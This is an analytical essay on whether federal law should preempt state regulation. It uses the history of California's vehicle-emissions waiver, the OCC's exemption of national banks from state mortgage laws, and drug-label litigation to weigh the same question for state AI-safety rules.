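Section 209(a) forbids states from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new cars, as quoted in Mondaq's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas endangerment finding*. Section 209(b) allows a waiver for any state that had emission standards, other than for crankcases, before March 30, 1966, and only California qualifies.

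The EPA must grant California's waiver unless it finds a disqualifying condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The agency may refuse if California was arbitrary in judging its rules protective enough, if the state doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if they are inconsistent with the Act's requirements for federal standards. In practice, the last condition is mostly about whether carmakers have enough time to develop the technology.

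Congress loosened the test in 1977. According to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, California's standards now only have to be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". Suppose federal law allows 10 units of carbon monoxide and 3 of nitrogen oxides. California may allow 12 and 1 if it reasonably judges that package to be as good for people's health. A car that meets California's package also counts as meeting the federal one, so the federal standard is not a floor for each pollutant. This flexibility makes sense because adjusting an engine to cut one pollutant can raise another.

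Section 177, which Congress added the same year, lets other states with air quality problems copy California's standards. These states must adopt standards identical to California's at least two years before the model year begins. The statute (U.S. Code, 2001) also forbids them from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", one that differs from the car certified in California.

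If every state could set its own emissions standard, carmakers might face 51 standards. The Clean Air Act gives each state other than California only two options, the federal standard or California's, which must be at least as protective overall. A state can therefore depart from the federal standard only by adopting California's stricter one. It can also return to the federal standard later, so the arrangement favours stricter rules without locking states into them. Virginia's governor, for example, announced in 2024 that his state would leave the Californian rules at the end of that year.

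### What California did with the waiver

The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers, though many of them covered small amendments to existing programs. It has refused only one outright, in 2008, for the state's first greenhouse-gas standards, and it reversed that decision the next year. Californians buy somewhat more than a tenth of the country's new cars. California and the states that have copied at least some of its standards together account for roughly 40%, which is enough to justify building cars for that market.

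Several emissions technologies spread to the rest of the country from California. The state required devices to capture crankcase fumes on 1963 models and limited nitrogen oxides from 1971, two years before the federal government did. It required on-board diagnostics, the system behind the "check engine" light, on 1988 models. In 1973 the EPA used the state as a trial market. It gave carmakers another year to meet the 1975 national standards but set tighter interim limits in California, so that they would have to start fitting catalytic converters there.

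This is decent evidence that a strict state can act as a testing ground, but it doesn't show that the technologies depended on one. The federal Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants, so carmakers would have needed catalytic converters anyway, though California probably got the technologies into cars sooner.

Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, calls this pattern "iterative federalism" in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2008). Federal law singles out a state as a second regulator, and the two levels of government then respond to each other repeatedly. Greenhouse-gas rules for cars followed this pattern. California passed a law on emissions from cars in 2002 and received its waiver in 2009, and the EPA issued the first federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars in 2010. California's pressure had helped to produce the federal standards, and for a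 few years they were in effect the single national standard, because California agreed to treat any car that met them as meeting its own. SB 53 has a similar provision for incident reports.

California also made mistakes. In 1990 it ordered large carmakers to ensure that 2% of the cars they sold in the state in 1998 were emission-free. Batteries weren't good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets. The damage was limited because most of the country had never adopted the rule.

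A second regulator can also catch what the first one misses. In 2014, road tests commissioned by a research group suggested that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen offered a software fix, but engineers at the California Air Resources Board, the state agency that writes the emission rules, kept testing until the company admitted in 2015 that it had used software to cheat on tests. The EPA also worked on the case, so California was not solely responsible for the result. California's contribution depended on having its own laboratory, which the authority to write a stricter rule doesn't by itself provide.

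### What a second standard costs

A stricter standard costs more to meet, even if Congress imposes it on the whole country. Having two standards adds a separate cost, because companies have to design, test and distribute two versions of a product. Only the cost of having two standards is relevant to the argument for uniformity.

Suppose a carmaker sells *N* cars a year, a share *a* of them in states with the Californian standard, and meeting that standard adds *d* to the cost of each car. Making a separate version costs another *K*. The company can build every car to the stricter standard, for *Nd*, or build two versions, for *K* + *aNd*. It will build two only if

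*K* < (1 − *a*)*Nd*.

Suppose a company sells a million cars, the stricter standard adds $200 to the cost of each, and the states that use it make up 40% of the market. Selling the stricter car everywhere adds $200 million. Making two versions adds $80 million plus *K*, the extra cost of splitting production, so the company will do so only if *K* is below $120 million. If the states covered grow to 60% of the market, that threshold falls to $80 million. Companies therefore tend to switch to a single version as more states join, and carmakers do certify many models for sale in all 50 states. The total extra cost can't exceed *Nd*, the cost of building every car to the stricter standard, but companies that choose a single version also sell Californian cars in states that didn't adopt the standard.

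Good figures for *K* are scarce. Most published estimates cover the cost of cleaner cars, not *K*. The National Academies committee recommended in 2006 that California keep its pioneering role, because it served as a proving ground for technology that benefits the rest of the country. The committee relied on expert judgment of the whole arrangement, not on a measured comparison between one standard and two.

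In 2019, when the Trump administration was weakening the federal greenhouse-gas standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a voluntary deal with California on stricter ones. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler took the administration's side in court. This split suggests that a second standard was not unbearable in itself, since we would then expect carmakers to have united against it. The later fight was over a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, which many carmakers would have opposed just as strongly if it had come from Congress.

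Greenhouse-gas rules limit the average emissions of the cars a company sells, so the same standard can be harder to meet in some states than in others, depending on what people buy. Car dealers complained in 2009 that a company might meet the average in California but miss it in a state where people buy more pickup trucks. California responded by letting companies pool their sales across the states that had adopted its rules. The legal text had allowed at most two standards from the beginning, but that limit became roughly true in practice only after this change.

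Averages can also cancel the benefit of a stricter state rule. Imagine a federal limit of 250 grams per mile across 100 cars, and a state limit of 200 grams that covers 40 of them. The company can then let the other 60 average about 283 grams and still meet the federal limit:

(100 × 250 − 40 × 200) / 60 ≈ 283.

When a federal rule limits the average emissions of a company's cars, selling cleaner cars in strict states lets the company sell dirtier ones elsewhere, which can leave national emissions unchanged. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (2012), by the economists Lawrence Goulder, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem, simulated this effect for 14 states that had planned to adopt California's greenhouse-gas limits. It found that extra emissions elsewhere would offset well over half of the reduction from new cars in those states. This is the most serious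 evidence against the two-standard system, though it counts against the benefits more than it shows any harm to the market. It applies only where the federal rule is a binding average, because a limit that every car has to meet would not let companies sell dirtier cars in other states.

### How Washington turned the waiver around

For half a century, the EPA occasionally delayed a waiver but never withdrew one. Then in 2019, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath* (2026), the federal car safety agency declared that its fuel-economy standards preempted all state limits on carbon emissions from vehicles, and the EPA withdrew California's waiver at the same time. The EPA also argued that California had no "compelling and extraordinary" need for greenhouse-gas standards, because climate change is global and the state's emissions don't settle over Los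 Angeles as smog does. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022 under President Biden.

Congress went further in 2025, passing three resolutions that canceled waivers for California's 2035 rule on gasoline cars and for two sets of truck standards. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a recent federal regulation by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not cover waivers. California and other states sued, and the case was still pending in early November 2026.

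Once Congress has canceled a rule in this way, the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. A future EPA therefore can't simply grant the waiver again, as it did in 2022. Nothing comparable stops an EPA from refusing a waiver. This makes protection easier to weaken than to restore, even though Congress designed the Clean Air Act to favor stronger protection.

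In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one dating from 2009. They covered cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. If the effort had succeeded, California would have been barred indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to restore the earlier position while the case continues. The legal question is whether a waiver is a "rule", because the Congressional Review Act generally covers rules but not orders, which decide a particular case (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). Howell thought the agency had reclassified the waivers to suit its purpose. The EPA argues that the Act allows Congress to review them and keeps courts out of the process (Law360, *EPA Says Calif. Can't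 Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*).

Senate Republican leaders asked an appeals court on November 4 to overturn Howell's ruling, saying she had usurped the Senate's control over its own procedure. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the Senate planned a September vote but did not hold it, and has effectively run out of time under its rules.

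### Does the bar outlive the federal standard?

Meanwhile, on February 12, 2026, the EPA removed the federal half of the arrangement for greenhouse gases by repealing every greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles. The standards depended on the agency's 2009 endangerment finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare, which it rescinded the same day. According to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency has no power to set such standards without the finding.

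In *Eliminating the Foundation*, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) set out the EPA's reasons. The agency now reads the Act to cover only pollution whose harm is local or regional. It also considers emissions from new American cars too small a share of the global total to count, and regulating them costly and futile. It dropped an earlier argument that climate science was too uncertain. Kranz and her colleagues point out that the Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007. The EPA replies that later decisions have changed the law.

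Yet the agency maintains, in a passage of the final rule quoted by the Environmental Law Institute, that the Act "continues to apply by its own force" to preempt state standards for new vehicles. In the terms of the earlier model, *f* is now zero for greenhouse gases, but the EPA says *c* remains.

Critics find this contradictory. Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025) observe in *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* that federal lawyers usually rely on the EPA's authority to set national limits on greenhouse gases when they argue that the Act displaces state climate rules. If the agency has no such authority, the lawyers can no longer rely on it. Carlson argued in 2025 that the repeal might therefore give states more freedom.

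The EPA probably has the stronger argument on section 209(a) itself. Congress wrote that bar into the statute, and its words cover any standard on emissions from new vehicles, whether or not a federal standard exists for the same gas. The 2019 appeals court ruling on net neutrality, by contrast, concerned a bar that the FCC had invented after giving up its own power. States can reply that "emissions" in section 209 ought to mean emissions of pollutants the Act covers, and that the EPA has just said greenhouse gases from cars are not among them. That reading is respectable, but to adopt it a court would have to limit a broad phrase by implication.

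The EPA's position is weaker where no express clause applies. In suits against New York and Vermont, which want oil and gas companies to help pay for climate damage, the Justice Department has invoked a comprehensive federal program for air pollutants that includes greenhouse gases. Georgetown Law's *After EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding* argues that the repeal strengthens the states' argument that federal regulation no longer occupies the field.

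The administration has a second statute to rely on. On March 12, 2026, the Justice Department sued California, arguing that federal fuel-economy standards preempt its limits on carbon dioxide from cars. Two federal trial courts rejected that argument in 2007. The standards preempt state law only while they are "in effect", and in 2025 Congress removed all penalties for breaking them. According to the Environmental Law Institute, the law professor Dan Farber has suggested that a standard without penalties is no longer in effect. A court may well disagree, since a rule can be binding without a penalty. If the Justice Department wins, the federal standards would block state limits even though carmakers face no federal penalty for breaking them.

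A coalition that includes Massachusetts and California filed the main challenge to the repeal on March 19. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that it was still pending on November 19. The possible rulings would lead to very different markets.

| Ruling on greenhouse gases from new cars | Federal standard | What states could do |
|---|---|---|
| The EPA has authority and must regulate | Yes, at a level the EPA chooses | California may seek a waiver, and others may copy it |
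| The EPA lacks authority, but the bar survives | None | Nothing without a waiver, which the EPA would probably refuse |
| The EPA lacks authority, and the bar falls with it | None | Each state could write its own standard, unless fuel-economy law blocks it |

The last row shows the patchwork Quigley feared. The duty to copy California word for word exists only as an exception to section 209(a), so if that bar no longer covers greenhouse gases, the limit of two standards also disappears. This helps explain why industry was uneasy about the repeal. Kranz and colleagues report that companies largely did not ask the EPA to rescind the finding and that many worried about lawsuits and state action. But carmakers don't want the old federal standards back either. Guillén (2026), in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, reported that they warned of "drastic actions", including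 limits on sales of gasoline cars, if the court revived those standards during the lawsuit. They apparently want a mild federal standard that keeps the states out. For now they have no such standard and little certainty that section 209(a) still blocks state rules.

### What carries over to AI models

The car market shows that a large industry can operate under two standards for decades. How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of rule. For a rule on how to train a frontier model, *K* is the cost of training and maintaining a second model, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost every developer would therefore train one model to the stricter standard, and a bad Californian training rule would spread in a way that the 1990 electric car rule did not.

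Filters and other safeguards that developers add after training are more like car parts, because a company can vary them by the user's location at modest cost. For reports and published frameworks, *K* is close to zero.

An AI version of section 177 would restrict states more than it seems to. If Congress chose California as the alternative regulator, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Illinois its audits, only if California adopted the same rules. Compliance would be simpler for developers, but a state like Illinois could no longer be the first to try a new rule.

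The tests for a waiver would also need rewriting. Regulators can measure exhaust in grams per mile, which helps them judge whether one set of rules is as protective as another. AI safety has no comparable unit for judging whether good incident reporting makes up for a missing audit. The requirement of "compelling and extraordinary conditions" fits AI even less well. Congress had Los Angeles smog in mind, and a catastrophe caused by AI would threaten California no more than Ohio. The EPA used the same reasoning against California's greenhouse-gas rules in 2008 and 2019, and a federal AI official could easily reuse it against state AI rules.

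The two-year wait before a copied standard takes effect would also suit AI poorly, because car designs last for years, while AI developers may release several generations of models before the rule begins. California would contribute less, too. It had an emissions laboratory and decades of experience when it helped expose Volkswagen's cheating, but it has nothing similar for frontier models yet.

Developers could provide better evidence on AI, because they already comply with more than one state law. They could publish how much more it costs to comply with all of them than with only the strictest on each point, listing staff time for duplicate filings separately from safety work. If the difference is a few salaries, uniformity is a poor reason to block state disclosure rules. The case for a single rule on training would be much stronger if a developer could point to two state requirements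 that no one model can satisfy, or to a release it canceled because of them. If Illinois's auditors find problems that the developers, California and the federal testers all missed, that would suggest that the additional state rules have a benefit.

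## Does a federal regulator keep protection up once states are shut out? The evidence from banking

Carmakers always had California as a second regulator, but national banks largely lost theirs in 2004, when a federal agency exempted them from state laws on risky mortgages. The mortgage market collapsed about three years later. Supporters of preemption expect an expert federal agency to protect people at least as well as the states did, while critics expect it to keep the states out and then do too little itself. Economists have studied the results of the 2004 decision closely enough to test both expectations.

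American banks can choose between a federal and a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises federally chartered banks, known as national banks. State-chartered banks answer to their home state and another federal agency. Before the crisis, many mortgages came from independent mortgage companies, which took no deposits and answered mainly to the states.

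### From state lending laws to a federal bar

Congress restricted high-cost mortgages in 1994 but set the price thresholds very high. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, put the share of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) above those thresholds at 1%. North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory lending in 1999, and Georgia followed in 2002. Such laws typically limited fees, penalties for early repayment and loans made without checking whether the borrower could repay.

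By the end of 2007, thirty states and Washington, D.C., had some kind of subprime law, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid and colleagues). Not all of these laws added protection. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) identified eight states whose laws covered no more loans than the federal law. Several of those states had passed their laws mainly to stop their own cities from adopting stricter ones.

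Georgia's law exposed investors who bought mortgages to lawsuits from borrowers, so credit rating agencies balked at rating securities backed by Georgia loans, and the legislature softened the law in 2003. That August, the OCC declared that the law did not bind National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary, First Franklin. In January 2004 it exempted every national bank from most state rules on the terms of credit, including interest rates, repayment schedules and the size of a loan relative to the value of the house. General state laws, such as those on contracts, torts and zoning, still applied to national banks.

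The OCC did add its own rule barring national banks from making loans that relied mainly on what a foreclosure would bring in, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Otherwise, federal regulators mostly used non-binding guidance, bank examinations and orders to individual banks, which Ding and colleagues describe as less strict and less transparent than the state laws. In the earlier model, *f* was above zero but below *s*, and outsiders had trouble telling how far below.

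New Century, a large subprime lender without a national charter, warned its investors that competitors owned by national banks might take market share because they could ignore state lending laws.

The exemption also covered companies that national banks owned. Michigan wanted to regulate a mortgage company owned by Wachovia, a national bank. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the state's mortgage lending requirements did not apply to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Watters v. Wachovia Bank, N.A.* (2007) explains. A national bank could therefore remove a lender from state regulation by buying it.

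### Writing rules and enforcing them

In its 2004 rules, the OCC also tried to stop states from enforcing the state laws that still applied to national banks. In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records to check whether they had broken the state's laws against discrimination. The OCC accepted that national banks had to obey those laws but claimed that state officials could not enforce them. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to block the request.

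In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected most of that claim by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote of the OCC's position, "The bark remains, but the bite does not." The National Bank Act reserves "visitorial powers" to the federal government, and the Court read that phrase to mean a supervisor's right to inspect an institution's books at any time, for any reason or none. An attorney general who sues, by contrast, has to state a plausible case and accept a judge's limits on demands for documents. New York could therefore sue the banks but could not demand their records on its own authority.

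The ruling restored only some of the states' power. States could sue national banks only under laws that still applied to those banks, so New York could sue over discrimination but not over a loan term that the 2004 rules had stopped it from regulating. A state that can't inspect a bank may also never learn that it has grounds to sue. The ruling came in June 2009, when the worst loans were already in default.

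### A regulator that depends on the banks it supervises

The OCC gets nearly all of its budget from fees that national banks pay, and none from yearly congressional appropriations. A bank that switches to a state charter stops paying those fees. The agency therefore has a financial reason to make a national charter attractive, and exemption from state law is one of the most valuable things it can offer. Ding and colleagues warn that such competition can make regulators unwilling to impose appropriate standards. They note that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the 2004 rules, and that out-of-state national banks gained much more market share in states with strong lending laws than elsewhere.

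The timing is suggestive, but banks also change charters for other reasons. Di Maggio and Kermani review research that found most switches before 2004 followed mergers or new banking policies, such as looser limits on interstate banking.

The same review also contains evidence against the theory. When federal and state supervisors examined the same kind of bank, the federal ones downgraded its rating about twice as often, so a bank looking for the most lenient examiner would have chosen a state charter. But those ratings measure a bank's soundness, and a mortgage that is bad for the borrower can be profitable for a bank that sells it to investors within weeks. The OCC may well have been strict about solvency, its main job, but lax about the consumer protection it had taken from the states.

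### What happened to the mortgages

Ding and colleagues compared about 1.1 million mortgages that lenders made from 2002 to 2006 and then sold to investors. They tracked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They divided the loans by whether a national bank or an independent company made them, whether the state had a strong lending law, and whether the loan came before or after the 2004 rules. They also controlled for factors including credit scores, local house prices and unemployment.

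Independent companies had to obey state law throughout, so their loans serve as a measure of how the whole market was changing. Let *b* be the odds of default on national banks' loans in strong-law states, relative to their loans in other states, and let *m* be the same measure for independent companies' loans in strong-law states. The effect of preemption is then

(*b* after / *b* before) / (*m* after / *m* before).

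For fixed-rate refinancing loans, *b* rose 32%, from 0.65 to about 0.86. The independents' figure rose roughly 10%. Dividing the first increase by the second (1.32 / 1.10) gives odds of default about 20% higher. If 12 of every 100 borrowers would otherwise have fallen seriously behind, about 14 did with that increase.

| Loan type | Effect on odds of default, 2004 loans | Effect, 2005–2006 loans | Borrowers who fell 90 days behind, all lenders |
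|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | +20% | +20% | 12.0% |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | +1.2% | −0.2% | 25.9% |
| Fixed-rate purchase | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative | 12.3% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative | 29.4% |

The study's table supports a narrower claim than the one in its summary, which is that preemption led to more defaults. The table shows a clear effect in one of the two safer loan categories and almost none in adjustable-rate loans, where borrowers got into the most trouble. The lack of effect on purchase loans makes some sense, since many state laws restrict them less. The small effect on adjustable-rate refinancing is harder to explain.

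The sample also leaves out loans that banks kept and loans that had already ended by December 2006, including the earliest foreclosures. Some of the change may have come from national banks buying risky lenders rather than loosening their own standards, although preemption made such purchases more attractive. Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010) notes that a program for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School funded the work. Attorneys general had an obvious interest in the answer.

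A later paper suggests that the true effect was larger. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016) found that national banks made many more loans with early repayment penalties once state limits no longer applied to them. Where national banks had a large market share, their competitors responded with other risky features that state law did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. If preemption also made the independents' loans worse, dividing by the independents' change removes part of the effect that Ding and his colleagues were trying to measure.

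Di Maggio and Kermani looked at whole counties instead of individual loans. Before 2004, national banks made between 5% and 88% of the mortgages in each county, so the new rules affected some places far more than others. They compared counties with many and few national bank loans, in states with and without strong lending laws, before and after the rules. Making all three comparisons together helps to separate the effect of preemption from that of the general housing boom.

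In states with strong lending laws, lending grew 11–15% more in the counties where national banks were most important than in those where they were least important. A 10% increase in lending raised yearly house price growth by 3.3 percentage points and employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants by about 2%. States without strong lending laws showed no such pattern, as one would expect if relief from those laws was the cause. The effect on lending and house prices also appeared when the comparison was limited to neighborhoods within ten miles of a border between a state with a strong lending law and one without.

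From 2004 to 2006, loan delinquencies were about 30% lower in the most affected counties, probably because rising prices and easy credit let struggling borrowers refinance. Anyone judging preemption in 2006 would have seen more credit, more jobs and fewer missed payments. But from 2008 to 2010, delinquencies were about 30% higher in those counties. Far more people were in default by then, so this increase was much larger in absolute terms than the earlier decrease. The evidence is weaker for these later years because the recession affected counties in many other ways.

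### Lenders the states still regulated

State authority did not prevent the crisis either. According to Ding and colleagues, lenders that federal law exempted from state rules made 16% of the high-cost loans in states with strong laws in 2004 and 46% in 2007, so other lenders made most of these loans in both years. Loans from independent companies, which had to obey the state laws, had a higher default risk than loans from national banks for every loan type and period studied.

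So preemption was at most one of several causes of the crisis. The state laws did not cover many of the features that made later loans dangerous, and a state regulator can be as slow as a federal one to see a new risk. Yet national banks' own loans generally performed better in states with strong laws than elsewhere, even after those banks became exempt, which suggests that the laws did some good where they applied.

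Other researchers have found that the laws reduced lending. One study compared neighboring counties on either side of state borders and found that stricter laws made people less likely to apply for a subprime loan or to get one. Another used data from eight large lenders for 1999 to 2004 and found fewer subprime loans in states with such laws. Before the crash, economists could reasonably see this as a drawback, since some of the people turned away would have repaid their loans. Afterward, part of it looked like a benefit. Di Maggio and Kermani, who review both studies, also cite research linking the laws to a 43% drop in early repayment penalties and fewer defaults among riskier borrowers. A fair verdict on the laws would require knowing how many good loans they prevented for each bad one, which none of this research measures.

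### How Congress corrected the 2004 rules

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress imposed stricter federal requirements on lenders and narrowed federal preemption of state law. The Act required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write and enforce federal rules. It also let states regulate the subsidiaries of national banks again, which *Watters* had barred.

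For the banks themselves, the act added section 25b to title 12 of the U.S. Code. Federal law now preempts a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or is displaced by another federal law. The OCC's 2004 rules had used a much looser test, whether a state law would "obstruct, impair, or condition" those powers. A court or the Comptroller must now decide the question case by case (Washington Legal Foundation, 2024). The OCC needs substantial evidence for its findings and must review each one at least every five years.

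The act kept the division of labor from *Cuomo* and extended it. State attorneys general may sue national banks to enforce the new bureau's regulations as well as state laws that still apply. Banks therefore face one federal standard but more than one enforcer, which is a middle course between a federal monopoly and fifty sets of rules.

A rough calculation shows the value of extra enforcers. Suppose a federal agency has a 10% chance of acting against a particular breach and each of five attorneys general independently has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them acts is

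1 − 0.90 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 30%.

If the federal agency loses interest, the chance falls to about 23% instead of zero. The Trump administration's attempt in 2025 to dismiss most of the bureau's staff made this a real concern. But state enforcers can't enforce a federal rule that the agency repeals or never writes, so they only partly replace state rules.

### The dispute over escrow interest

The narrower test has been hard to apply. Many mortgage lenders collect money each month for property taxes and insurance and hold it in an escrow account until the bills come due. New York requires lenders to pay interest on that money, but Bank of America refused, saying federal law preempted the requirement. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2022, reasoning that states may not control a national bank's federal powers, however small the effect.

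In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It told lower courts to make "a practical assessment" of how much a state law interferes by comparing it with laws in earlier cases. Those range from a New York law that stopped banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements, which the Court had struck down, to a Kentucky law that made banks hand over abandoned deposits, which it had upheld. A requirement to pay interest on escrow falls between the two, and the Court did not say which it more closely resembles.

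Appeals courts have since split. The First and Ninth Circuits ruled in 2025 that such interest laws can stand, but on May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again held that federal law preempts New York's. The court cited two rules the OCC had proposed the previous December, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC finalizes rules confirming preemption of state mortgage interest on escrow laws* (2026) reports.

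The OCC issued both rules ten days later. In one, it confirms that national banks have a federal power to decide whether to pay interest on escrow. In the other, it concludes that laws in New York and 13 other states and territories interfere with that power. Federal law does not require the interest, so both *f* and *c* are zero in the earlier model. The rules turn a supposed freedom from regulation into a federal right that state law conflicts with, and the AI moratorium would have needed a similar right.

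Critics told the OCC that it had not looked closely enough at each state's law. Its *Preemption Determination* (2026) replies that preemption is mainly a question of law, and that a test based on financial harm would give different answers for different banks and economic conditions. That worry is reasonable, but the agency also says that it did not rely on "any technical studies or data", which is hard to reconcile with the practical assessment the Supreme Court asked for.

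The policy may do less harm than the process suggests. One commenter sent the OCC a study of Iowa, which repealed its requirement that lenders pay interest on escrow accounts. The study found that lenders had recovered most of that interest by charging borrowers higher fees, and that fees fell substantially after the repeal. If the same is true in New York, borrowers there will lose little.

Ten states sued over the new rules in August 2026, according to *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption* (Finkelstein, 2026). The OCC has since asked the court in Portland, Oregon, to dismiss the case or move it elsewhere, and the states oppose the request, according to Law360's *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit*. *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026) describes critics who accuse the agency of reviving an approach that Congress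 had curtailed. Their complaint fairly describes the OCC's ambitions, although the escrow rule is far narrower than the 2004 rules.

### A federal AI regulator

AI developers could not switch regulators as banks can, because no state offers an alternative to the federal office that the FRONTIER Act would create. The bill gives that office very little power to charge fees, so it would depend on Congress for money. It would therefore lack the OCC's incentive to be lenient in order to keep fee-paying companies, but it could lose funding if Congress lost interest. If Congress funded the office through fees instead, a handful of developers would pay nearly all of them, and the office might reduce its own income by slowing one company's releases.

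The OCC's other weakness was that its main job was to keep banks solvent, and protecting borrowers came second. The same problem could easily recur under the FRONTIER Act, which would put AI safety in the Commerce Department. The department's main job is to promote American business, so an office there could treat safety as secondary even if it were expert and well staffed.

*Cuomo* also helps explain what the bill would do. The three subjects on which it would bar new state duties are disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the nearest AI equivalents of inspecting a bank's books. States could still enforce their general laws in court, but they would have fewer ways of finding out that something had gone wrong. Letting states enforce the federal duties would help only if they could also see what developers report to the federal government.

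Congress could borrow some of Dodd-Frank's safeguards, such as the five-year review and the requirement of substantial evidence. The escrow dispute shows that Congress should also define what counts as evidence. It could, for instance, require the agency to show what its own rules on the subject have achieved before it displaces a state's rules.

Better data could settle parts of the banking dispute. Economists could repeat the mortgage studies with loans that banks kept and loans that ended before December 2006. The new escrow rules also create a natural experiment, because they exempt national banks from the interest laws while state-chartered banks generally remain bound by them. If national banks' fees in the 14 states and territories fall by about as much as borrowers lose in interest, the policy will look sound even to people who dislike how the OCC reached it.

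Waiting for outcomes before judging a federal AI regulator would be a mistake. Ding and his colleagues had 1.1 million loans to study and still published six years after the rules took effect, by which time the harm was done. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model might not follow smaller incidents that researchers could count. Congress would have to judge the regulator by its work instead, such as how many developers it inspects, what it makes them fix, and whether it finds problems before journalists or state officials do. California, New York and Illinois could start publishing the same information about their own laws now, so that Congress could compare the federal regulator's work with theirs if it ever blocks those laws.

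## Does meeting the federal rule end the duty to do more? The evidence from drug labels

Lawsuits under state law can have much the same effect as stricter state safety rules, because a company that meets every federal requirement can still lose to a jury that thinks it should have done more. Drug companies have fought over this for decades, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the exact text of a prescription drug's label before the drug goes on sale. The companies argue that this approval settles which warnings the label needs. Injured patients argue that it only sets a minimum, and that a company must warn people when it learns of a new danger.

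The Supreme Court decided four drug cases on this point between 2009 and 2019. Congress wrote an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but never wrote one for prescription drugs, so the companies had to show that state and federal law conflicted.

### A warning the company was free to add

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to her clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, an antinausea drug, by "IV push", an injection directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. An IV drip would have removed almost all of that risk. Phenergan's label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but did not specifically warn about IV push. A jury found the manufacturer, Wyeth, liable and put her damages at $7.4 million.

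Wyeth argued that it could not legally have changed a label the FDA had approved. But an FDA regulation lets a brand-name manufacturer add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for the change, before the FDA approves it. The company needs new information, which can include a new analysis of old data, and the FDA may later reject the change. Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analyzed. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not block her claim. The FDA's approval of the old label did not prove that it would have refused a stronger one, and the Court would find a conflict only on "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused.

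The FDA had taken Wyeth's side. When it proposed new rules on the format of labels in 2000, it said they would not preempt state law. But in the preamble to the final rules in 2006, it declared federal labeling law both a "floor" and a "ceiling", so that approval of a label overrode conflicting state law. The Court gave the preamble no weight, partly because the FDA had given the states no chance to comment on this position, and partly because the agency had for decades treated state lawsuits as a useful supplement to its own work and did not properly explain the change. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the FDA might still be able to set a maximum for particular warnings through a proper regulation.

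Levine's case also shows why companies distrust juries. There was evidence that the assistant had given her more than the dose on the label and had kept injecting after she complained. A different jury might have blamed the clinic, which had already settled with her, and not Wyeth.

### A warning the company was not allowed to add

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder that studies have found in up to 29% of patients who take the drug that long. Their doctors had prescribed the brand-name version, Reglan, in 2001 and 2002, but their pharmacists supplied a generic, as state law allowed.

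Since 1984, generic manufacturers have been able to get a drug approved by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market, without repeating the clinical trials. In return, the generic's label has to match the brand-name label. The FDA reads its rules to forbid a generic company from strengthening a warning on its own, or even sending doctors substantial new warnings. The company can only ask the FDA to have the brand-name label changed. If it is changed, every generic label changes too.

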